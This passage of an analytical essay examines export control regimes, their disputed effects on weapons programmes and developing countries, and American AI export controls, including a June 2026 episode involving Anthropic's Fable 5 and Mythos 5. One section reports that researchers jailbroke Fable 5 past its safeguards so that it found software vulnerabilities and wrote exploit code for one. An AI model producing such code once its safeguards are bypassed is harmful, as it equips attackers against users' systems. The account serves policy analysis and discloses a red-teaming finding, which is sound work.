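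When Brazil voted in favour in 2024, it had just finished chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and South Africa had taken over as chair. A government can evidently run a regime and still think that developing countries have grounds to complain about it. South Africa's chair had promised to work with members and non-members on responsible transfers, with special consideration for developing states.

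SIPRI found few if any signs that the votes had damaged cooperation among the group's members, and it judged Russia's invasion of Ukraine far more disruptive. It was more worried about governments outside the regimes. Many states that supported the resolutions or abstained have based their export controls on the regimes' lists, often with American or European help, and they could lose interest in keeping those lists up to date.

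### What China wants, and what the others want

Many governments and commentators see the resolutions as a response to American restrictions on selling China advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. The United States says it wants to keep this technology from the Chinese military. It says any sale to a Chinese firm could end up supplying the defence industry, because China's policy of "military–civil fusion" aims to give the armed forces the benefit of civilian advances. But American officials have also talked about using export controls to stay ahead in key technologies. China has taken that as proof that the controls serve geopolitical competition, and has asked for consultations at the World Trade Organization.

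The timing of the first resolution fits this explanation. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that China's representative at the UN drew attention to the "abuse" of export controls. An observer also connected the resolution with AUKUS, the pact in which Britain and the United States agreed in September 2021 to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The change of wording in 2024 fits too. The Assembly's concern in 2021 was about exports to developing countries, but in 2024 it was about exports to "Member States, especially developing countries", which covers China whether or not it counts as developing.

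The Movement's older grievances have little to do with chips. It was complaining about the Australia Group before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, when American policy towards China was far more relaxed. SIPRI thinks the resolutions drew on resentment of how the regimes admit members, but perhaps more on anger at national export controls and at American and European sanctions. Some governments also feel that the treaties have delivered little of the cooperation they promised. The Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries at the UN, has long objected that bodies such as the IAEA spend less on peaceful uses than on security work.

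China's self-interest doesn't make the older complaints wrong, but it makes the votes hard to interpret, because a vote in favour could be a protest against pump licences, chip controls or the embargo on Cuba.

The General Assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), from China's state news agency, reports that the foreign ministry welcomed a "high vote" but gave no count. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the resolution made specific demands about removing undue restrictions and that attempts to build a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular. He began by saying that AI and other emerging technologies were widening the gap between rich and poor countries, so the complaint first made about chemicals and reactors now extends to AI.

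The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft five weeks earlier. In Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), China's foreign ministry summarised the resolution as saying that states should balance development with security, strengthen the UN's role and avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The ministry also described carrying out the resolution as a priority of the Global Security Initiative, China's programme for international security.

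### How much trade have the controls cost?

Defenders of the controls have long complained that critics don't say how much trade they lost and seldom list refusals in which the buyer's purpose was plainly peaceful. The complaint has some merit, because although denial notifications are confidential, a company that couldn't get equipment for its fertiliser plant knows that it couldn't, and its government could say so publicly. The 2021 resolution invited governments to identify undue restrictions for a report by the Secretary-General. Yet according to SIPRI, the Assembly's debates in 2024 did little to show what prevents technology from reaching developing countries. Delegates mostly discussed how much trade needs a licence and how many licences governments refuse.

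EU governments refused 813 exports of dual-use goods in 2022, worth roughly €1 billion, or about 0.04 per cent of the value of the Union's goods exports. The exports refused in 2024 were worth €0.2 billion. Orders connected with Russia probably explain much of the difference.

But total EU exports are the wrong comparison, because most of them are cars, medicines, food and other goods that need no such licence, and many go to rich countries. Testing the Movement's claim would require knowing the share of developing countries' orders for controlled goods that suppliers refused. Even the figure of one refusal in forty individual applications, calculated from the 2024 data, combines all destinations.

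The price of a refused item can also be a poor measure of the loss. Suppose a public vaccine institute is building a €40 million plant, and a supplier's government refuses it a €300,000 fermenter. The statistics record €300,000, even if the plant stands idle for two years while the institute looks for another supplier. The statistics record nothing if the government approves the fermenter after nine months, or if the institute never applies because the manufacturer told it not to bother. On the other hand, some of the 813 refused orders were presumably meant for weapons programmes, and stopping those did not reduce legitimate trade.

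The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its members have refused exports to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If that is accurate, it suggests that a typical member of the Movement has lost little nuclear trade through refusals while a small number of states, probably including Iran, have lost a great deal, so the average loss would describe neither group well.

### Do export controls help development?

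Some Western governments argue that there is no evidence that the controls measurably harm development. They also cite studies that find that countries with export controls tend to take part more in high-technology and dual-use trade. A supplier may well feel safer selling to a country that checks its own exports, so part of this relationship could be causal.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. A country that starts making machine tools has something worth controlling, and its trading partners will probably press it to pass a control law. Countries that joined the European Union adopted its export controls when they entered its market. Richer countries can also more easily pay for both factories and customs officers. The correlation therefore can't show that a poor importer would buy more fermenters if it passed a control law, and it is even weaker evidence of how suppliers' licensing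 rules affect that importer.

The American rule change of 2005, which extended licensing for chemical-plant equipment to many countries at once, would allow a better test. If licensing discourages trade, American sales to those countries should have fallen relative to sales to Australia Group members. This comparison would also reflect delays and abandoned orders, which are not included in counts of refusals.

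Sanctions complicate any such estimate. SIPRI notes recent analyses in which supplier restrictions are only one factor among many, and sanctions often matter more than export controls. A Cuban factory that can't buy an American pump is affected the same way whether an embargo or a control list blocked the sale, but abolishing the Australia Group wouldn't let it buy the pump, because the embargo would still apply.

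On this evidence, the controls have probably led suppliers to refuse few goods to most developing countries, but the number of orders they delayed or deterred is unknown. The Movement hasn't shown that the controls do serious general harm, though the suppliers haven't ruled it out either. The suppliers could settle the question more easily because they hold most of the records.

### Is the treatment unequal?

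Unequal treatment is easier to establish, because governments publish some of the rules that create it. Kenya and Germany both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, yet American exporters need licences for more kinds of goods when they sell to Kenya than to Germany. The nine destinations covered by the EU's standing export permission are all rich.

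Treating states differently isn't necessarily unfair. Goods are more likely to be diverted in a country whose customs service doesn't inspect cargo, so a supplier has good reason to take more care when exporting there. Most of the factors in the two groups' guidelines concern risks of this kind. They still put poor countries at a disadvantage, because those countries can less easily afford good customs services and licensing offices. Training and equipment can reduce that disadvantage, and the United States and the EU pay for some of both.

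The charge of discrimination is strongest when a government relies on a state's membership or friendship instead of examining the risk. Because the Australia Group doesn't admit countries that merely buy listed goods, an American licensing exemption for members excludes those countries, however well they behave. The benefits given to the United Arab Emirates for investment and military ties have the same fault, as does India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. The Movement can't easily unite against India's exemption, since India is a member of the Movement.

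The Movement is right that several national rules and the exceptions for favoured states treat countries unequally. It is mostly wrong if it means that the groups designed their criteria to hold back poor countries, because suppliers approve the great majority of applications and would be unlikely to do so if that were their aim.

### Who should write the rules?

The Movement's best-supported complaint is that developing countries are excluded from making the rules. Only three of its members have a vote in either group. Adherents take on the duties without a vote, and many other governments have met their obligations to the Security Council by copying control lists that they didn't help write.

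Western governments reply that the regimes provide public goods. Anyone may use the guidelines and lists for free, members offer advice and training, and no outsider has to adopt anything. This is all true, but a list can still be bad for a country that copies it. If an entry sets the size limit for fermenters too low, small vaccine makers in importing countries will have to deal with the extra licences, and their governments have no seat at the meeting that sets the limit.

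The Movement's own solution is a universal negotiation. The 2021 and 2024 resolutions both state that "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" are the best way to deal with proliferation. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that this is possible. Its parties negotiated lists of chemicals, called schedules, and restricted trade in them with states outside the convention. But they didn't change the schedules until 2019, when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents after a 2018 poisoning in England. The schedules also leave out the pumps and reactor vessels on the Australia Group's list. A universal forum could probably agree on broad principles but might struggle with technical details such as the outlet temperature of a turboexpander.

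Opening the existing groups to all countries would give every new member a veto, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group already finds it hard to reach agreement. This may be why China dropped the demand for open membership in 2024, although it could also have been trying to win votes.

The groups could give outsiders a say without a veto in several ways. They could publish draft list changes and invite comments from importing countries. They could release totals of refusals by type of goods and by the treaty status of the recipient, which would reveal no intelligence about individual buyers. Governments could give a refused buyer their reasons whenever secrecy allows, and let it reply. SIPRI similarly urges the regimes to share more of their work and create opportunities for substantive input from non-members "as appropriate and feasible".

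Suppliers have a practical reason to do this. A control list works better when the countries that trans-ship listed goods, and increasingly manufacture them, also enforce it, and most of those countries are free to stop updating their copies of the list. If their governments see the lists as a tool of American policy, they could keep a licensing law that formally satisfies the Security Council but make very little effort to enforce it.

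## Have the controls slowed weapons programmes?

The controls have probably delayed several weapons programmes and made them more expensive, but there is little evidence that they have ever stopped a determined government on their own. Much of the evidence on their effects dates from before 1992, when the nuclear rules had large gaps, so it partly reflects weaker controls than those now in force.

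### Iraq and the unlisted machine tool

Until 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had only its trigger list, and Iraq got around most of it. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that one member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty put much of its secret weapons effort into buying unlisted dual-use goods, which it then used to build trigger-list items. The group doesn't name the country, but it means Iraq. Governments that would never have sold Iraq an enrichment plant could still let companies sell it the machine tools to make parts for one.

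Suppliers blocked little of this, and outsiders learned the size of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq still failed to build a bomb. According to Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, it tried five ways of enriching uranium in ten years and produced only tiny quantities, none of it suitable for a bomb. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the cost at roughly a billion dollars, while Kroenig says many billions. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq, if left alone, might have made a first bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date was too early, because Saddam Hussein's government had demoralised its scientists through distrust and interference.

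Hymans also mentions that the programme had come to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers. A buyer who has to hide what a purchase is for can't easily hold an open tender or complain about faulty goods, so secrecy may have caused some of the waste that Hymans blames on bad management.

Early export controls did not stop Iraq's chemical weapons programme. Britain began requiring export licences for eight chemicals in April 1984 and the Australia Group first met in 1985, yet Iraq was still using mustard gas and nerve agents in 1988. The controls covered few chemicals and came after Iraq had bought much of its equipment.

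### Libya's chemical plant at Rabta

In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, and called it a pharmaceutical factory. The West German company Imhausen-Chemie organised much of the project and used false paperwork to hide the destination. The Australia Group already existed, but its members had concentrated on chemicals, and a chemical weapons plant also needs vessels, pumps and engineers. The West German government at first doubted American warnings about the company but accepted them in 1989. A court jailed the company's head the following year.

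Brockmann credits the affair with significantly strengthening controls on chemical weapons and their ingredients. The Australia Group later added manufacturing equipment to its lists. This came too late to stop Libya from finishing the Rabta plant and making mustard gas there. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003 and declared about 25 tonnes of the gas in 2004. A second plant, which it began building underground at Tarhuna, apparently never produced any.

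The difference between the two plants suggests that the controls may have slowed Libya's programme, but by the time of the second plant Libya was also under UN sanctions and American threats. The evidence from Syria is less favourable to the controls. Britain restricted chemical sales to both countries in 1989, yet Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients in 2013. Scholars have studied chemical and biological controls much less than nuclear ones, so any judgement of how well the chemical and biological controls work has to rest largely on cases like these.

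### Pakistan, refused and then supplied

France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but, under American pressure, told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale. This denied Pakistan a major item, but Pakistan had another route. In 1974 A. Q. Khan, who had worked in the Netherlands for the European enrichment consortium URENCO, had passed on its designs for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that most recent programmes have used to enrich uranium. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the centrifuge project and ordered from URENCO's suppliers in Europe. By Stewart's account, Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

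Most of what Khan bought was dual-use and not on any control list. In 1976 British officials noticed that Pakistan was looking for inverters, electrical devices common in lifts and factories. Since the suppliers no longer met, Britain asked other manufacturers not to supply them and decided in 1978 to impose its own export control. An official in the Department of Trade doubted that the control would work and worried about its effect on ordinary exports, but saw no other practical way to stop the sale. Britain then approached five countries that it believed made inverters and six more that might. It did not approach other countries that could have started making them, including China, Spain and South Korea. These steps took at least two years, and Pakistan's first centrifuges were running by the end.

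China later gave Pakistan far more than any European company had sold it. Kroenig reports that China transferred bomb-grade uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. China was then outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, fifteen years after Khan returned there.

Khan's network then became a supplier, selling to Iran, Libya and North Korea from 1987 to 2002. According to the Wilson Center, Kroenig has argued that Khan acted with the Pakistani government's acquiescence and support. If so, a better Pakistani licensing law would have changed little. The network also had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, because neither place had strong controls at the time. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that officials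 usually react to such methods after buyers have adopted them.

Libya bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant from Khan in 1997. When it gave up the programme six years later, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

### Iran

Iran's enrichment programme began in the mid-1980s and relied on technology from Khan. China also agreed to build Iran a plant to convert uranium into the form that centrifuges use, but withdrew in 1997 under American pressure. Iran kept the drawings and built the plant itself at Isfahan.

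The predicted date of an Iranian bomb kept moving later. Kroenig cites an American intelligence estimate from 2007 that Iran might build one as early as 2009. Hymans notes that by January 2013 Israeli intelligence had moved its earliest date to 2015 or 2016. In October 2024, Kimball and Davenport wrote in *Further Escalation in the Middle East Increases the Risk of a Second Nuclear-Armed State in the Region* that Iran already knew how to build a nuclear explosive but still hadn't done so.

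It is hard to say how much of the forty-year delay the suppliers caused. According to the same 2007 American estimate, Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, so part of the delay was Iran's own choice. Disney's *Our Own Worst Enemy* describes how Western governments had meanwhile added sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations to sanctions. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

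Disney feared that such pressure would unite Iran's leaders behind a bomb, and the Arms Control Association has warned that further attacks would strengthen the domestic case for building one. Hymans similarly argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 set off Iraq's secret programme. Export controls probably carry less of this risk, because refusing a licence for a vacuum pump kills nobody and is an irritation that few people hear about.

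### What happens when governments help

The main statistical argument for the controls is that outside help speeds up weapons programmes, so refusing help should slow them down. Kroenig's study, which covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, is the best-known attempt to test whether outside help speeds them up. Kroenig defined sensitive assistance as help with designing a weapon or building an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or a large supply of bomb-grade material. Ordinary reactors didn't count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance and nine acquired weapons in that period, but only China, Israel and Pakistan did both.

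Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 per cent, or about eightfold, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. Among the 18 states that already had weapons programmes, the risk was a little over four times as high for those that received assistance. Because countries that get help differ from those that don't, Kroenig also compared recipients with the most similar non-recipients, and estimated an increase of more than 1,200 per cent.

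These large multiples apply to a low base rate. There were nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years, or about one in 650, so even eight times the average risk would be just over 1 per cent a year. The estimate also depends on three successful recipients. Kroenig got much the same result after removing each in turn, but it would be unwise to put much weight on the exact figure.

A bigger difficulty is that Kroenig measured help from governments, not export controls. France helped Israel, the Soviet Union helped China and China helped Pakistan because their leaders saw an advantage in it, and a licensing system can't stop the government that runs it. It is also hard to infer the effect of failing to get one lathe from the effect of receiving a whole reprocessing plant.

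In Kroenig's list, France, West Germany and Italy gave seven of the twelve recipients their first sensitive help, all between 1959 and 1980. Every new recipient after that dealt with China or Pakistan. The Western suppliers had evidently become more careful before the rules of 1992, so American pressure and the promise of restraint in the 1978 guidelines probably mattered more than the later control lists.

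Researchers disagree about whether ordinary civilian help is dangerous too. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased the odds.

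Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to get them once they sought them. Miller accepts that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also attract foreign intelligence agencies and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, adds that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

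The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of cooperation, from agreements to train physicists to power stations under inspection. Together they support strict limits on enrichment and reprocessing and fairly generous terms for reactors, which is roughly the position the Nuclear Suppliers Group reached in 2011.

### Could they have managed without imports?

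*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the most direct case against supply controls. Kemp, a former State Department adviser, studied the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. The paper concludes that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with small teams and modest technical resources. In Kemp's view, technology was a real barrier until ordinary manufacturing caught up during the 1970s and 1980s.

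If that is right, the dual-use list of 1992 came after the barrier had gone. Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls, though, because they still restrict better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Several countries that mastered the centrifuge, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp's alternative, quoted in MIT News' *3 Questions*, is "the difficult business of politics", meaning reducing the threats and the prestige that make governments want the bomb.

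Hymans is equally sceptical of the controls but starts from nearly the opposite observation, that recent weapons programmes have been slower than earlier ones. They should have been quick if bombs had become easy to make.

| Weapons projects, as counted by Hymans | Started before 1970 | Started since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | 10 |
| Succeeded by 2013 | 7 | 3 |
| Average time to success | About 7 years | About 17 years |

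Hymans attributes the slowdown to management. Most of the early projects belonged to states that let their scientists get on with the work, whereas rulers interfered in many of the later ones. Hymans argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the export controls can't be the main cause, because both were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown began in the 1970s.

The argument from timing is good but incomplete. Controls in the 1970s were patchy, but France did cancel Pakistan's reprocessing plant, and governments had become warier of selling such plants. Bad management and scarce supplies can also make each other worse. Kemp says that in Libya, and possibly Iraq, technology barriers could add to the weaknesses of the state's institutions. A badly run programme may be stuck for years without a part that a competent one could design around, so the controls probably work best against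 the governments least able to build a bomb anyway.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Deterrence might be the controls' greatest success, but a study like Hymans's can't detect it, because it counts only projects to which a country's leaders were firmly committed. A government that considered a weapons programme in 1995 but dropped the idea because it thought it would never get the equipment may have left no trace.

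Export controls are only one possible explanation for the slower spread of nuclear weapons after 1974. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts seven new nuclear-armed states between 1945 and 1974 but only two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, one state acquired weapons and one gave them up. Gheorghe argues that sellers competing for customers spread the technology until the United States and the Soviet Union restrained them. The timing of the slowdown closely matches the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but more states were also joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had come into force in 1970. A simpler possibility is that the states with the strongest motives had already built their bombs.

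Suppliers also tend to refuse buyers they suspect, who are more likely than others to have weapons programmes, so a simple comparison of refused buyers with others would make refusals appear to cause the programmes. Matching similar countries, as Kroenig did, helps with differences in wealth or alliances, but no data set contains a good measure of how much a leader wanted nuclear weapons. A proper test would compare refused orders with similar orders that were approved, but the necessary records are confidential.

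### Prevention, delay, cost and intelligence

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the controls have stopped a country from building a bomb. The closest case is South Korea, which cancelled its order for a French reprocessing plant in January 1976 and gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards. However, France hadn't refused the sale. South Korea cancelled under heavy pressure from the United States, whose military support it could hardly do without. Kroenig's example is Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and then China for help from the 1960s, got none from either and never built a bomb. But Kroenig also lists France as helping Egypt with reprocessing in 1980, so a lack of help can't be the whole explanation.

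It is much more plausible that the controls delayed programmes. The gap between Hymans's early and late successes is about ten years. If supply controls account for even a quarter of that, which is a guess, they added two or three years per programme. Even a short delay can matter, because leaders keep deciding whether to speed up, pause or stop, and in the meantime a war, a change of ruler or a better offer can change the decision. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, still had no bomb in 2003, when he traded away the programme. Other governments had about fifteen years to intervene in Pakistan's programme but made poor use of them, partly because the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

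The controls almost certainly raise costs, since secret buyers pay middlemen and sometimes receive the wrong goods. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) is otherwise doubtful about traditional controls but accepts that they sometimes slow programmes, make them more expensive or stigmatise them. But money seldom seems to have decided whether a programme succeeded. In Hymans's data, the states that failed were richer on average when they started ($5,520 a head in 1990 prices) than those that succeeded ($3,773).

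Better intelligence may be the most underrated effect of the controls. Britain worked out from Pakistan's attempts to buy inverters that it was building centrifuges. In 1995 UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and this helped force Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme. Miller argues that regular foreign purchases give intelligence agencies openings to watch a nuclear programme and even infiltrate it. A licensing system adds to these openings because it requires a written record of who wants the goods and why.

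Refusing exports makes weapons programmes harder to monitor, though, because a buyer who expects a refusal will use a front company or stop importing. Kemp notes that a home-built centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. Information also has to reach someone who will act on it. Iraq bought on a huge scale in the 1980s, but the purchases didn't reveal the programme in time.

### Does refusal create new suppliers?

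Cutting off supply sometimes leads a country to build its own reactors outside safeguards. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 test, and India went on to build reactors of the same general type by itself. The eight power reactors that India kept closed to inspectors in its 2008 deal were all Indian-built. They would have come with safeguards if foreign suppliers had provided them under the usual terms.

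Making an item at home usually takes longer than buying it, so domestic production reduces the effect of an export refusal but doesn't eliminate it. Governments also want their own industries for other reasons, including jobs and pride, and India had such ambitions well before 1974. But once a state can make an item, the original suppliers can no longer withhold it, and they may face a new competitor that follows none of their export rules.

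This has happened twice with serious consequences. The Soviet Union stopped helping China in 1960, before China's enrichment and reprocessing plants were finished. China tested a bomb four years later, ahead of its own schedule, and went on to supply Pakistan, Algeria and Iran. Pakistan lost its French reprocessing plant in 1977 and ten years later was the source of Iran's centrifuges. Both countries had political reasons for the sales, so refusal didn't make them exporters. But it did make them less dependent on the older suppliers, so by the time they started selling, a threat to cut them off carried little weight.

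## How have states been sorted for access to AI, and who has objected?

The United States was the first to try to sort the whole world for access to AI, using the kind of country lists it already applied to pumps and fermenters. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It put every country into one of three tiers, which determined how easily a buyer could get advanced AI chips and the weights of certain models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying destinations that accepted security conditions.

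The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary at BIS, on the administration's assessment that "AI applications are as sensitive as nuclear weapons".

### Three tiers of countries

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips and controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners | Eligible chips without a licence, if the buyer certified that it met security and storage rules |
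| 2 | Most other countries | By licence, through a programme for approved buyers, or under an exemption for small volumes |
| 3 | States under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and also Macau | Continued restrictions on both |

Earlier American controls on AI covered chips and the equipment for making them. The Diffusion Rule added model weights because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

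The rule also limited where companies could put their AI computing power. Under the approved-buyer programme, a company from a top-tier country could place no more than 25 per cent of it outside that tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with 100,000 chips could therefore put at most 7,000 of them in Brazil, regardless of how well it secured them.

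Neither supplier group has a limit like this. A nuclear supplier may refuse to sell Brazil a reactor, but the guidelines don't cap Brazil's share of the supplier's business. The caps make more sense as a way to keep AI development in the United States and allied countries. According to the United States Studies Centre, one worry behind the rule was that Gulf states with plenty of money and energy would attract the data centres that train the most advanced models.

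The tiers didn't follow membership of the export control regimes. Critics emphasized that the rule put Portugal and Austria in the middle tier even though both belong to the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Researchers at RAND and the Carnegie Endowment proposed a published procedure that would let a country move up a tier by showing that it complied with the rules and had adopted technical safeguards. This would have resembled the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 conditions for enrichment technology, which specify what a government must do.

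The American companies Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle also objected, warning that the rule would drive away foreign customers without stopping adversaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, days before most of it was due to apply. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with allies. It is hard to tell which objection counted for more, but the administration's later comments were mostly about business. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, called the rule "divorced from commercial reality".

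BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes the announcement as a decision not to enforce the new requirements, which it did not repeal, and says that a rule from November 2023 still applied. Under that rule, an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or another arms-embargoed state, wherever the company itself is located. The rule therefore controls sales by ownership more than by destination. A supplier needs a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Portugal, but may not need one to sell them to a Portuguese company there.

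The United Arab Emirates was one of the main reasons the Diffusion Rule was made to apply worldwide. By July 2026 the UAE was in the favoured country group A:5, and its approved buyers could get the chips without a licence.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

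Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes its central requirement, that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

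The letter applied the usual deemed-export rules inside the United States, so a permanent resident in Texas could legally use Fable, but a colleague on a work visa could not. The letter probably also covered an American citizen working in Paris, because it named every destination abroad.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans, whom the letter didn't restrict. A passport check at sign-up wouldn't have been enough, because many customers are companies that build the model into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a sales platform or coding tool may send requests to the model automatically. The model's developer sees the company's account, but the person typing could be an employee or contractor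 of any nationality.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said the vulnerabilities it exposed were minor and already known. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the letter denied foreigners an ability they could have got from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it.

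Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so under the letters a hospital in London was in the same legal position as one in Shanghai, even though Britain belongs to every export control regime and receives special treatment under AUKUS.

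Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

The June letter made it harder for other developers to decline a voluntary arrangement, set up by a presidential order of 2 June, for showing new models to the government before release. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools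 at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

### Why a rule for named countries stopped everyone

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, a catch-all that lets BIS require a licence by letter where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

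A control aimed at a few intelligence services ended up, in two steps, stopping a dentist in Ohio from using a chatbot.

Commerce first extended the restriction from the named countries to every foreign person. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this odd, and the letter gives no reason for it. The most likely reason is diversion. BIS can require a licence to sell a pump to Dubai if it fears the pump will go on to Iran. The same reasoning applied to an AI model covers the whole world, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from almost anywhere under almost any name. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but says that using this rule to cover every foreign person, whatever the country or use, is unprecedented.

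Anthropic then extended the restriction to Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Commerce might have avoided this if its letter had not covered foreigners inside the United States. Companies can block connections and payments from a particular country fairly quickly, although a determined user can get round such a block. They can't tell from a connection inside the United States whether the user is American, and Anthropic had never collected its users' nationalities.

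Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what made these models different from others with similar abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted, and whether Commerce had gone through the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no review by other departments and that the law didn't require one for an is-informed letter. That may be a good answer for the military-intelligence ground, but it is weaker for the emerging-technology ground, which has its own procedure.

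### Is using a model an export?

Even if Commerce could control the models, it still had to show that letting someone use one is an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

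The letter treated the model itself as the controlled item, which Commerce had never done; the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The letter also named no item for which the models were "required", so it didn't show that they met the test for controlled technology.

The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access could therefore transfer much of what the model can do, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories use the technique. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the machine-readable version that customers run, yet giving a foreigner that version isn't a deemed export. This reply is legally sound as far as it goes, but it is less persuasive as policy if distillation is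 much easier than reconstructing code, and it doesn't address the separate worry that a single answer might be dangerous.

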